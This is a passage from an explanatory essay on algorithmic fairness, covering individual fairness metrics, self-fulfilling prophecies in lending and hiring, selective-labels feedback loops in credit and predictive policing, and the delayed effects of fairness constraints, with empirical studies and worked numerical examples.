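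Human experts may not correct the problem. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, points out that averaging many judgements removes random errors but not shared prejudice. If experts tend to place members of S 0.1 too far from comparable outsiders, enlarging the panel from ten to a thousand will not remove that error.

Dwork and colleagues allow for correcting the metric, and mention that some colleges add points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. The correction works if someone knows roughly how large the distortion is. Fleisher recommends using group measures alongside individual fairness, because a prejudice that can't be seen in any single comparison may show up in the totals. The two-step method above already includes a group measure, since it requires parity.

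Eva would drop the individual metric and compare groups by their actual outcome rates. If 20% of S and 10% of outsiders default, a lender's average risk estimates for the two groups should differ by 10 percentage points. This needs no panel or second algorithm. But a lender could swap the risk scores of strong and weak applicants in S without changing the average, so the rule would not detect the self-fulfilling prophecy. Eva replies that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would detect many such swaps. Still, past injustice can affect default rates as easily as credit scores, and a bank cannot observe whether the people it rejected would have defaulted.

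### The moral judgement behind similarity

In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) call the move from a moral principle to a metric a "technical sleight-of-hand". People who disagree about fairness can all accept that similar people deserve similar treatment, because their disagreement is about what makes people similar.

Fleisher illustrates this with two universities. One prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each could define a metric under which its admissions satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Calling the first university's policy unfair and the second's fair, or less unfair, requires a moral judgement that the condition doesn't supply.

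This objection shows that individual fairness fails as a definition of fairness, but it is a weaker argument against using it as a safeguard. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public, so the first university would have to defend its use of race openly. Once people had agreed on a metric, the condition would prevent the university from quietly making exceptions. Fleisher also thinks the method is worth keeping as one tool among several.

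People may find it hard to agree on who counts as similar. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) criticises Dwork and colleagues for relying on a metric "agreed upon by society", because similarity is contested and people understand it differently in different settings. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) is more hopeful about the underlying principles, arguing that individual and group fairness express the same moral concerns, so a dispute between their supporters need not be a clash of basic values.

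Even with an agreed metric, some unfair decisions would satisfy the condition. Fleisher's simplest example is a college that rejects everyone and so treats similar applicants identically. A profit-seeking bank has little reason to do this, because the lost business would count as a loss in the linear program. But an agency that scores defendants could raise everyone's risk score by the same amount without cause and still satisfy the condition. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) looks for other ways to exploit the condition when the decision is a score.

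Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions officer may be unable to rank a gifted violinist against a gifted mathematician, and a slightly higher test score for one of them would not decide between them. They are not equally good candidates, because a small advantage would break a tie between equals, and there may be no correct number for the distance between them. A cautious regulator could set the distance to 1 for such pairs, which would let the college treat the two applicants as differently as it liked. The condition would then protect each of them only through comparisons with other violinists or other mathematicians.

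## How can choosing the wrong people damage a whole group's record?

If a bank lends to the wrong members of a protected group, many of them default, and someone who reads the bank's records years later may conclude that the whole group is a bad risk. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy in the "Catalog of Evils", and a bank can cause it through malice or carelessness.

A malicious bank deliberately lends to members of group S who are unlikely to repay, so that it can later argue there is no point in "wasting" resources on S. Dwork and colleagues call this "senseless", and the bank loses money on every bad loan. The plan would appeal only to a decision-maker who cared more about excluding S than about the losses, or to an employee who could leave someone else to bear them.

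An organisation can also damage a group's record through carelessness, without any such motive. A bank might choose members of S at random because it has a target to meet and doesn't want to pay for proper checks. An organisation that knows little about S can do worse than random, as the employer who recruited only finance graduates did.

Dwork and colleagues add a variant about job interviews. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the best ones, who might compete well with the strongest other candidates. A firm could then point to a long list of minority candidates it had considered and judged not good enough. Dwork and colleagues write only that this "apparently occurs", citing a private communication from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky.

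### Forty places for each group

Suppose 100 people in S and 100 people outside it (T) apply for a company's training course. The company gives 40 places to each group, so it satisfies statistical parity. Forty people in S and 60 in T are qualified, meaning they would pass the course. The company chooses carefully from T, and all 40 of those trainees pass. The number of trainees from S who pass depends on how the company chooses them.

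| Method of choosing | Places | Passes | Failures | Qualified people turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, carefully | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| S, carefully | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| S, at random (on average) | 40 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| S, with hostile intent | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After random selection, a manager who sees only the pass rates will find 40% for S and 100% for T. He may conclude that applicants from T are two and a half times as likely to be qualified, when they are only one and a half times as likely. He may also wrongly conclude that the company cannot fill 40 places with good trainees from S. After hostile selection, he may think that nobody in S can pass.

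Even careful selection can mislead someone who judges the groups by their pass rates. If the company picks only people who go on to pass, both groups have perfect pass rates, which might suggest that they have equal shares of qualified applicants. In every case, the pass rates depend on whom the company chose as well as on who applied.

Acting on the false conclusion can seem to confirm it. Suppose the company chose at random from S this year. Next year the applicants are similar, but the manager gives all 80 places to T. Passes rise from 56 to 60, because T has 60 qualified applicants. The manager can present this as an improvement, although careful selection from both groups would have produced 80 passes. The company also stops collecting evidence about S, since it no longer trains anyone from that group.

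To expose the mistake, someone would need the application files of both the rejected and the accepted applicants. If the company selected randomly from S, 40% of each set would be qualified. After hostile selection, two-thirds of the rejected applicants from S are qualified and none of the accepted ones are. The files would also let the manager compare trainees from S and T who had the same qualifications when they applied, and who do equally well in this example. Real files are an imperfect measure of qualifications, so results from another company that had trained the rejected applicants would be better evidence.

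The files can also help separate malice from carelessness. Random selection from S would produce between 11 and 21 passes about 98% of the time, so a result of zero would be almost impossible by chance. But this reasoning requires knowing that 40 of the applicants were qualified. Without the files, zero passes could equally mean that no applicants were qualified.

### Merton's false beliefs

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) for a false belief that becomes true because it changes how people act. He built on a sentence by an earlier sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton's first example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but it fails after depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money.

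*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a sociology handbook, points out that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. He described white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers who were shut out of the unions took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists took this as proof that they had been right. Merton replied that Black strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries where the unions had since admitted Black members. This is reasonable evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, though he gave no figures and much else had changed in those decades.

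Dwork and colleagues use Merton's term without citing him, and they mean something different by it. His prophecy begins with a false belief that becomes true, as when the bank becomes insolvent or the excluded workers break strikes. The catalogue's version doesn't require a false belief, since a malicious bank may know that S contains good borrowers and a careless one may have no opinion. The people in S also don't change. In the training example, 40 of them are qualified both before and after the selection, and only the record is misleading.

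One process can lead to the other. If banks believe the misleading record and stop lending to S, some of its members may lose businesses that a loan would have saved. They would then be worse risks than before, making the false belief partly true.

Merton also described something close to the malicious form. Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, and a politician from the state then argued that Black people were inferior because they had less than a quarter as many doctors per head. Merton wrote of people who made sure education funds were not "wasted on these incompetents" and then cited the shortage of Black graduates as proof. Dwork and colleagues also put "wasting" in quotation marks when describing the malicious bank.

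But the officials in Merton's example gave nearly all Black children a worse education, rather than picking weak students over strong ones, so the shortage of doctors was real. Merton also thought that people who produce such evidence often come to believe it, which makes a deliberate plot hard to tell from prejudice. Dwork and colleagues offer no real case of the malicious form, and the field studies that follow did not find one. To document it, an investigator would have to show that the decision-maker recognised better candidates in S and rejected them in order to damage the group's record.

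### Biased managers in French supermarkets

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tested whether managers' bias makes minority employees perform worse. They studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. Because French law forbids asking about ethnicity, they identified minority workers by their names. About 28% of the cashiers had North African or sub-Saharan African names.

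The cashiers had six-month contracts and no say in their schedules. A computer program assigned their shifts, so each cashier worked with different managers on different days, more or less at random. To measure bias, Glover and colleagues gave the managers an implicit association test, in which they sorted French and North African names, along with words such as "reliable" and "incompetent", as fast as they could. Managers who sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words for bad employees got higher bias scores. By the usual thresholds, two-thirds of the managers had a moderate to severe bias.

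A biased manager might simply manage everyone badly. Glover and colleagues therefore measured how much each cashier's work changed between more and less biased managers, and compared the changes for minority cashiers and others. The table gives the extra change for minority cashiers when a manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers studied | Extra change for minority cashiers |
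|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1 percentage point |
| Time worked beyond the schedule | about 0 minutes | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |

Apart from the effect on absences, these differences are small. They are probably underestimates, because people's scores on this kind of test vary a good deal from one sitting to the next.

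The managers do not seem to have been openly hostile. In a telephone survey that about half of the cashiers answered, minority workers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks. Biased managers were less likely to assign them to cleaning. Minority workers were also slightly less likely to remember the biased managers, which suggests that these managers interacted with them less. Cashiers of all backgrounds worked faster under managers they later remembered.

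None of this showed in the company's average figures. Majority cashiers served an estimated 162 customers a day, and minority cashiers served about three more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 14 more. Glover and colleagues think the company may have set a higher standard for hiring minority workers because it expected less from minority applicants with the same qualifications. Biased managers would then have held these stronger recruits back to about the same average as everyone else.

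This part of the evidence is weaker, because most managers were biased and the estimate for unbiased managers is based on only about 300 working days. The same result could also occur if the company disliked hiring minority workers and accepted only very good ones, though Glover and colleagues consider that less likely.

The experiment supports Merton's prophecy, since low expectations seem to have lowered performance. Economists had mostly explained such effects by saying that people had less reason to acquire skills, but here the same person with the same skills worked differently from one day to the next. The study does not show either of the catalogue's forms, because nobody chose weak minority cashiers. If anything, the company chose unusually strong ones, and their unequal treatment was hidden because their records equalled those of other cashiers.

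### One surgeon's bad outcome

The catalogue's warning also depends on a later observer who blames a whole group for the failures of a few members. Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, found that doctors did this to female surgeons. She studied how physicians changed their referrals after one of their patients died within a week of an operation, using a 20% sample of claims from 2008 to 2012 under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

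Sarsons compared 7,757 matched pairs of surgeons, each made up of a man and a woman with similar experience who had performed the same or a very similar procedure on patients of similar age and risk. Before the patient's death, each surgeon received about 0.65 referrals a quarter from the referring physician. Afterwards, the woman's referrals fell by 34%, while the man's grew more slowly. Sarsons estimates that physicians would treat a man with three patient deaths like a woman with one.

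The death also affected women who had nothing to do with it. The share of the physician's new referrals that went to other women in the same specialty fell by 53%. After a death under a male surgeon, the physician was no less likely to start referring to other men. A woman's unexpectedly good result had no statistically significant benefit for other women.

Some of this could be a sensible response to limited information. Physicians in the data referred patients to an average of 15.5 men and 2.5 women a year, so each woman's results made up a much larger share of what a physician knew about surgeons of her sex. But a physician who reasoned this way should also have learned from women's successes. The deaths were also poor evidence against women. Sarsons found that female surgeons had slightly better results than men after adjusting for patient risk, and that a death was no more predictive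 of another death for women than for men. OR Manager's *Study* (2025) describes a later study of more than 2.2 million Medicare patients, in which patients of female surgeons had lower mortality.

Male surgeons' patients might have been sicker in ways that Sarsons's claims data did not record, which would make their deaths less surprising. She calculated that to explain the gap, this hidden difference would have to be roughly large enough to move a patient from the lowest decile of risk to the seventh. Female surgeons might also have turned patients away after a death, but that would not explain why physicians sent fewer patients to other female surgeons.

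The damage stayed fairly local, since physicians outside the referring physician's practice did not change their referrals to the surgeon. It also shrank as the physician gained experience with the surgeon, and the gap between men and women disappeared when the surgeon had successfully treated about 22 of the physician's patients in the previous year. *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, which covers 4.5 million joint replacements, also presents evidence that primary care physicians respond to the results of their own patients. A bank's loan records could spread a false impression further, because every lending officer can consult them.

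These results support the step that the malicious and careless forms share, in which a few failures lower the standing of a whole group. They do not show how the failures came about. The physicians had not picked bad surgeons, and the deaths were rare events that happened to male surgeons too.

### Interview quotas in American football

The best-known interview quota is the Rooney Rule of the National Football League (NFL). Since 2003, a team looking for a head coach has had to interview at least one minority candidate, but it can hire anyone. The rule is still in force and now includes in-person interview requirements, according to VAVEL's *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule* (2026). Teams could comply in the way Zarsky described, by interviewing minority candidates without looking for the best ones.

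The average number of minority head coaches rose after 2003, from 2.23 a season before the rule to 3.76 after it, according to Andscape's *New study minority coaches still fare worse during NFL hiring process*. The gains did not last for Black coaches. Their number reached a record seven in 2011, but Herring (2026) counts three in *Here Are All The Black NFL Head Coaches In 2026*.

Researchers disagree about whether the rule caused the rise. DuBois (2016), in *The Impact of "Soft" Affirmative Action Policies on Minority Hiring*, compared NFL head coaches with two groups the rule did not cover, college head coaches and NFL coordinators, who rank just below head coaches. If attitudes to race were improving everywhere, minority hiring should have risen in all three jobs, but it rose more sharply among NFL head coaches. Oxford University Press's *“Soft” affirmative action in the National Football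 League* (2016) reports her estimate that a minority candidate became 19% to 21% more likely to fill a vacancy.

Solow, Solow and Walker (2010) found no evidence that the rule had increased the number of minority head coaches. They used records from 1970 to early 2009 and accounted for coaches' performance, age and experience. Among coaches who were already coordinators, they found no sign that race affected promotion to head coach.

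The main barrier may come earlier, and an interview requirement for the top job does little for assistants who never become serious candidates for it. A study of three decades of coaching careers, described by George Washington University's business school, found that white coaches were nearly twice as likely as others to become coordinators. The gap existed before and after the rule. Chris Rider, who worked on the same line of research, told Georgetown's McDonough School of Business that diversity among head coaches would have increased even without the rule.

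The disagreement also reflects how few cases there are. NFL teams hired only 35 head coaches between 2013 and 2017. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, divides the hires by the number of Black coaches interviewed:

| Black coaches interviewed | Vacancies | Black coaches hired |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22 | 1 |
| More than one | 12 | 4 |

If each of the 22 lone candidates had been one of five equal contenders, teams would have hired about four of them. The figures are consistent with teams interviewing one Black coach for show. However, the teams that interviewed several Black coaches may have already wanted to hire one, so adding a second interview might not have changed the other teams' decisions.

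Many coaches distrust the rule. In *'I don't want to be the Rooney'*, Rhim, Kahler and Reid (2026) report that more than 20 coaches spoke to ESPN about the problems they face. "The Rooney" is the candidate whom a team interviews because of the rule. But interviewing someone for show is different from interviewing the wrong person. A team that has already chosen its coach may invite an excellent minority candidate and still not consider him seriously.

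Quotas can also encourage carelessness in teams that do want to hire the best person. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2021), the economist Alessandro Pavan explained how enlarging the pool of candidates can backfire, even if the new candidates come from minorities. An employer with limited time may drop a minority candidate after a weak first impression and look for someone new instead of evaluating the first candidate further. The employer then sees more minority candidates but learns less about each. This comes close to the careless form, because a poor process produces rejections that are weak evidence about the people rejected.

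The NFL studies count interviews, promotions and hires, which are not enough to test Zarsky's claim. Researchers would also need to know which minority coaches each team could have invited and how their records compared with those of the coaches it did invite.

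## What happens when the rejected never get a chance to prove a prediction wrong?

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it wrongly expects a group to default and rejects everyone in it, it never sees the repayments that would reveal the mistake. Computer scientists call this problem "selective labels" because the decision-maker sees the outcome, or "label", only for the people it selected.

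The self-fulfilling prophecy in the catalogue depends on people the bank accepted, whose defaults make up the bad record. With selective labels, the rejected group has no record, so the bank keeps relying on its initial beliefs.

Mistakes in a group's favour tend to correct themselves. Suppose a bank lends to any group in which it expects at least 85% to repay. It expects 90% of group A and 80% of group B to repay, but the true rates are the reverse. It lends to A, sees a fifth of the borrowers default, and stops. It never lends to B, so it never learns that 90% of B would repay. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) applies this asymmetry to an economic model of hiring. In the model, an employer who is too optimistic about a group hires more of its members and discovers the mistake, while one who is too pessimistic hires fewer and stays pessimistic.

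Few real banks refuse an entire group. A bank is more likely to refuse certain applicants within the group, such as those with no credit history, and then it learns only about those it accepts.

### The subprime trap

Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, show that a bank can permanently shut out a group even if it knows that the group is as profitable on average as any other. Their model has a majority group (W), a minority group (B), a mainstream bank and a more expensive subprime bank. Profits from each group vary from period to period and follow a normal distribution with the same average, μ. The mainstream bank knows μ and how much the profits from W vary, but it overestimates how much the profits from B vary.

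This matters because the bank has a risk limit. Under a "value at risk" rule, the chance of losing more than some amount R must not exceed, say, 5%. In a normal distribution, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. If σ̂ is the bank's estimate of the standard deviation for B, a bank that judged B separately would lend only if

σ̂ ≤ (μ + R) / 1.645.

The paper's full condition applies the limit to both groups' loans together, so lending to B also depends on how risky it is to lend to W. The condition adds the standard deviations of the two groups' profits, which overstates the combined risk unless those profits rise and fall together.

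This example of the simpler version uses invented numbers. The bank can make one batch of loans to B each month, with an average profit of $50,000, and its loss limit is $280,000. The highest standard deviation it can accept is therefore about $201,000. The true standard deviation is $180,000, so the bank could safely lend, but it believes the figure is $400,000 and refuses. Because it made no loans, it has no new results a month later and refuses again. Members of B borrow from the subprime bank, which can tolerate more variation because its higher interest rate raises its average profit.

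Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose a temporary subsidy, just large enough to bring the mainstream bank within its limit. In the simpler version, the subsidy equals 1.645σ̂ − μ − R, which is $328,000 in the first month. The bank then lends, sees the result and revises its estimate. The table assumes that B's monthly profits vary as much as is typical for their true standard deviation.

| Months of lending so far | Bank's estimate of the standard deviation | Subsidy needed for the next month |
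|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $328,000 |
| 1 | $283,000 | $135,000 |
| 2 | $253,000 | $87,000 |
| 5 | $220,000 | $31,000 |
| 10 | $203,000 | $3,000 |
| 12 | $199,000 | $0 |

After a year the bank can lend to B without help, and in the model, competition then forces the subprime bank to drop its extra charge. The subsidies cost about $745,000 if a regulator pays them outright. A guarantee that paid out only after a loss would probably cost less.

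The escape is quick because the paper's updating rule gives the bank's initial belief the weight of a single month's result. The first month of lending cuts the estimate from $400,000 to $283,000, whatever the profit. If the bank gave its initial belief the weight of ten months, it would need 149 months of subsidised lending.

The subsidy also ends only if B really is a safe enough risk. If the true standard deviation were above $201,000, the bank would learn that its caution was justified, and either the payments would have to continue or the lending would have to stop. The model leaves out credit reports, which would let the mainstream bank see how members of B had repaid other lenders.

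### Thin credit files

Credit reports are less informative about some groups than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit records of 50 million American consumers to test how well a widely used score predicted default. They faced the selective-labels problem, since nobody knows whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid, so they looked at how rejected applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, default on other loans predicted default on the mortgage well.

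Their main measure is the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. It was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. In a separate model of mortgage lending, they estimated that the random error in the scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

A noisy score hurts strong applicants most, because a sensible lender gives it less weight and relies more on the group average. Suppose creditworthiness averages 620 in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 50, but the error in the score has a standard deviation of 25 in one group and 55 in the other. If an applicant from each group scores 700, the lender's best estimate is 684 for the applicant with the more reliable score and 656 for the other. A cutoff of 670 would accept the first and reject the second. Noise helps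 weak applicants, because it moves their estimates up towards the average.

Better software would do little to close the gap in accuracy. When Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group, the gap hardly changed. About half of it came from the contents of the credit files, such as few loans, short histories and past defaults. They estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in mortgage approval rates by roughly half.

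They suggest that the problem can perpetuate itself, and call this "credit score hysteresis". People who cannot borrow now will have less in their credit files later, so the next lender will be just as unsure about them. The lenders in their model know exactly how noisy each group's scores are, so a creditworthy applicant can lose out for lack of data even when the bank is right about her group. A subsidy that corrected the bank's beliefs would not help her, because she needs a loan that she can repay and that the lender will report.

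### Patrols and recorded crime

Police have a similar problem if they decide where to patrol using records of crimes found on earlier patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, a town has one police officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood that matches its colour. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour.

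Suppose crime is equally common in both places and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer records her first two crimes in A, the urn holds three red balls and one black, and she has a 75% chance of going to A the next morning. She will find more crime in A because she is there more often, so she never discovers that the rates are equal. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%.

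Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols that go to B eventually approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give B only 52%. The shift towards B can take a very long time. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the difference in rates alone would take more than 30 billion recorded crimes to reduce A's share to 10%. Over any realistic period, early luck and the starting record matter far more than the difference in rates.

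Real systems speed up the process by discarding old data. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day and ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When they paired the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with nearly all of them. They also simulated a year of decisions by PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime from past incidents. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right shares.

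The model assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, that the system keeps only counts, and, in its simplest form, that residents never report crimes. A defender of such software can reasonably object to the last assumption, because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported crimes are accurate and make up half the weight of the data, A's long-run share in the 10% and 11% example is 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. But Ensign and colleagues point out that the error grows when crime rates differ more, which is when a system for directing patrols would be most useful. They also cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. Drug use, the offence in their simulation, seldom has a victim who would call the police.

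Their own remedy is to discard some records. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system should keep only 10% of the crimes officers find there, and 90% of those they find in B. Neighbourhoods with equal crime rates would then add equal numbers of records on average. In the simulations, this correction brought the patrols close to the right shares. The correction can't help a neighbourhood that patrols have stopped visiting, because there are no records to keep.

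*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could have caused this, but so could biased records from before the program existed.

### Managers after a bad first hire

Hiring offers better evidence of a loop. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) followed 7,615 managers who began hiring at a large American retailer between 2009 and 2016. For each vacancy, the personnel office drew up a shortlist from a common pool of applicants, and the manager chose from it. Applicants could not pick their manager.

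Benson and Lepage counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or lost the job within three months. This happened at similar rates for both groups, with 21% of Black hires and 19% of white hires. But after a bad first experience with Black workers, the Black share of a manager's hires fell by around 14% over the next three rounds of hiring and around 5% over the three after that. A bad first experience with white workers had no clear effect.

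Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences, good and bad together, reduced later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year at this company. This combined estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, but the effect of a bad first experience with Black workers is better established.

Prejudice could produce a similar pattern if hostile managers drove out their Black recruits and then avoided hiring more, but such managers should have had repeated bad experiences. Instead, managers who had already had a bad experience were less likely to have another with their later Black hires, which suggests they had started to demand more from Black applicants. The effect was also stronger among inexperienced managers, who had less other evidence to draw on.

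High turnover kept managers hiring, and the difference shrank over time. After 12 rounds, or about two and a half years, managers with a bad first experience were still 5 percentage points less likely than others to have hired another Black worker.

Lepage had earlier tested the mechanism in an online experiment, described in the online appendix to *Experience-Based Discrimination*. In the basic version, 297 people played employers for 15 rounds. In each round they hired one worker from either group A (150 members) or group B (50 members) and earned money for every puzzle that worker had solved. Employers whose first hire from B had solved fewer puzzles than the average worker in A later hired about 0.6 fewer workers from B, compared with an average of about five.

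Two variations support the explanation. When 135 other employers had to hire from B in every round, a bad hire did less lasting damage to their opinion of the group, because they went on to see other workers. When Lepage paid a bonus for each hire from B, worth as much as two solved puzzles, a bad first hire no longer reduced later hiring. The bonus worked much like the subsidy in the lending model. Participants earned only about $3 each, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a real firm.

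### Interviews for uncertain applicants

An employer could instead look for evidence deliberately. Computer scientists distinguish "exploitation", choosing the option that looks best now, from "exploration", choosing an uncertain option partly to learn about it. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared the two approaches using applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company.

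Their ordinary algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. Their exploring algorithm ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate of that chance. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%. The algorithm has data on hundreds of people like the first, so her range is 18% to 22%, but on very few like the second, so her range is 10% to 30%. The exploring algorithm interviews the second because the top of her range is higher. If people like her do badly, the range narrows and they lose that advantage.

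| | Human recruiters | Ordinary algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The ordinary algorithm also learned from the outcomes of its choices, but it never chose anyone for the sake of learning, and it selected less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. The exploring algorithm selected far more, though it was not instructed to increase diversity. Its choices were still much better than the recruiters', although its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary algorithm's. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

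The hiring rates are estimates, because the company had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This would mislead if recruiters had noticed something important that the data left out. To check, Li and colleagues compared applicants approved by strict and lenient recruiters, since the company assigned résumés to recruiters at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones, so the recruiters do not seem to have had useful extra information.

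The study has two other limits. First, the algorithms could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed, so the researchers never saw a full cycle of exploration. Second, a job offer reflects the judgement of the company's interviewers, who may be biased, and Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small number of the people hired.

### Measuring fairness with missing outcomes

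A bank that never sees what rejected applicants would have done also has trouble checking its own fairness. Suppose the bank lends to 10 of the 50 good borrowers in S and 40 of the 50 outside S. This violates equal opportunity, because 20% of good borrowers in S get loans, compared with 80% of those outside S. But if the bank checks only the people it lent to, it will find that every good borrower in both groups got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this check always shows perfect equality, however unfair the bank is. Most earlier methods for planning fair decisions over time avoid the problem by assuming that the decision-maker sees everyone's outcome.

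Their method, SELLF, uses a second model to estimate the missing outcomes. Errors in these estimates distort the measured gap between groups, and the more people the bank rejects, the more outcomes the model has to estimate. Suppose the bank rejects 60% of S, and the model underestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 10 percentage points but is correct for everyone else. The repayment rate for S as a whole will then look 6 percentage points lower than it is, because 60% of 10 is 6.

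To estimate these errors, SELLF gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. This works only if the bank has accepted some such people, so the method penalises lending rules that make the accepted and rejected groups too different. In practice, it pushes the bank to lend to more doubtful applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in a simulation in which repayment raises a person's credit score by one point and default lowers it by one. The lender started with 1,000 units of money. The gap below is the difference between the groups in how likely people who would repay are to get a loan.

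| Method | Gap between groups | Lender's money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Earlier fairness method, checking only borrowers | 37 points | 1,627 |
| The same method, seeing everyone's outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

SELLF did slightly better than a method with access to the hidden outcomes. It also cost the lender about 60% of the profit it could have made, which few banks would accept voluntarily. In a simulation of school admissions based on a Brazilian exam, SELLF left a gap of 12 points in the groups' pass rates, well above the target of 5, and no other method did better. All the tests used invented rules for how people change over time, and each method had 500,000 simulated steps in which to learn. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that training a rule by using it on real people might be infeasible when the stakes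 are high.

### The cost to the people tried out

Exploration raises a moral problem because the decision-maker learns from other people's failures. An unsuccessful interview wastes an afternoon, but a borrower who defaults may lose savings or a home and will find it harder to borrow again, while what the bank learns mostly benefits later applicants. The subsidy in the lending model protects the bank against losses but does nothing for borrowers who default. In another simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a court decides whom to release on bail. Exploration there means releasing some people whom the court would otherwise have jailed, and any new crimes they committed would harm other people.

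Refusing to explore also harms people, including good borrowers who pay subprime rates for years and defendants who stay in jail although they would not have reoffended. These people are harder to identify because nobody sees what they would have done. The case for exploration is therefore strongest where a failed trial does little harm, as with an interview or a small loan.

The exploring algorithm also raises a question of fairness between applicants, because it favors an unfamiliar applicant over an equally promising one whose outcome it can predict with more certainty. If a similarity metric put the two at distance 0, individual fairness would require equal chances for both. A lottery can satisfy that requirement and still produce evidence. In the earlier linear program example, Cleo had a 40% chance of a loan although the bank expected to lose $200 on it. Dwork and colleagues introduced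 the lottery to treat similar people similarly, but a bank that lent to 40% of applicants like Cleo would also learn whether its predictions about them were right.

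## Can a fairness rule lower the standing of the group it is meant to help?

A rule that makes a bank lend to more members of a protected group can leave the group with lower credit scores, because some of the extra borrowers will default. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens. They compared a bank that only maximises profit with one that must also satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity, and found that either rule can raise or lower the group's average score.

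### One round of lending

In their model, everyone has a credit score x, and π(x) is the share of a group with that score. The bank's selection policy, τ(x), is the probability that it lends to a member of the group with score x. People with score x repay with probability ρ(x), whichever group they belong to. Repayment changes a borrower's score by c₊ points and default changes it by c₋ points, a negative number. The expected change for a borrower is

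Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

People who don't get a loan keep the same score. The change in the group's average score is therefore

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If she repays with probability ρ, the expected change is 225ρ − 150, which is positive only when ρ is above two-thirds. In a protected group S of 100 people, 20 repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.5. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

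| Loans | Expected repayments | Expected defaults | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | +12.75 |
| 80 | 54 | 26 | +1.5 |
| 90 | 59 | 31 | −2.25 |

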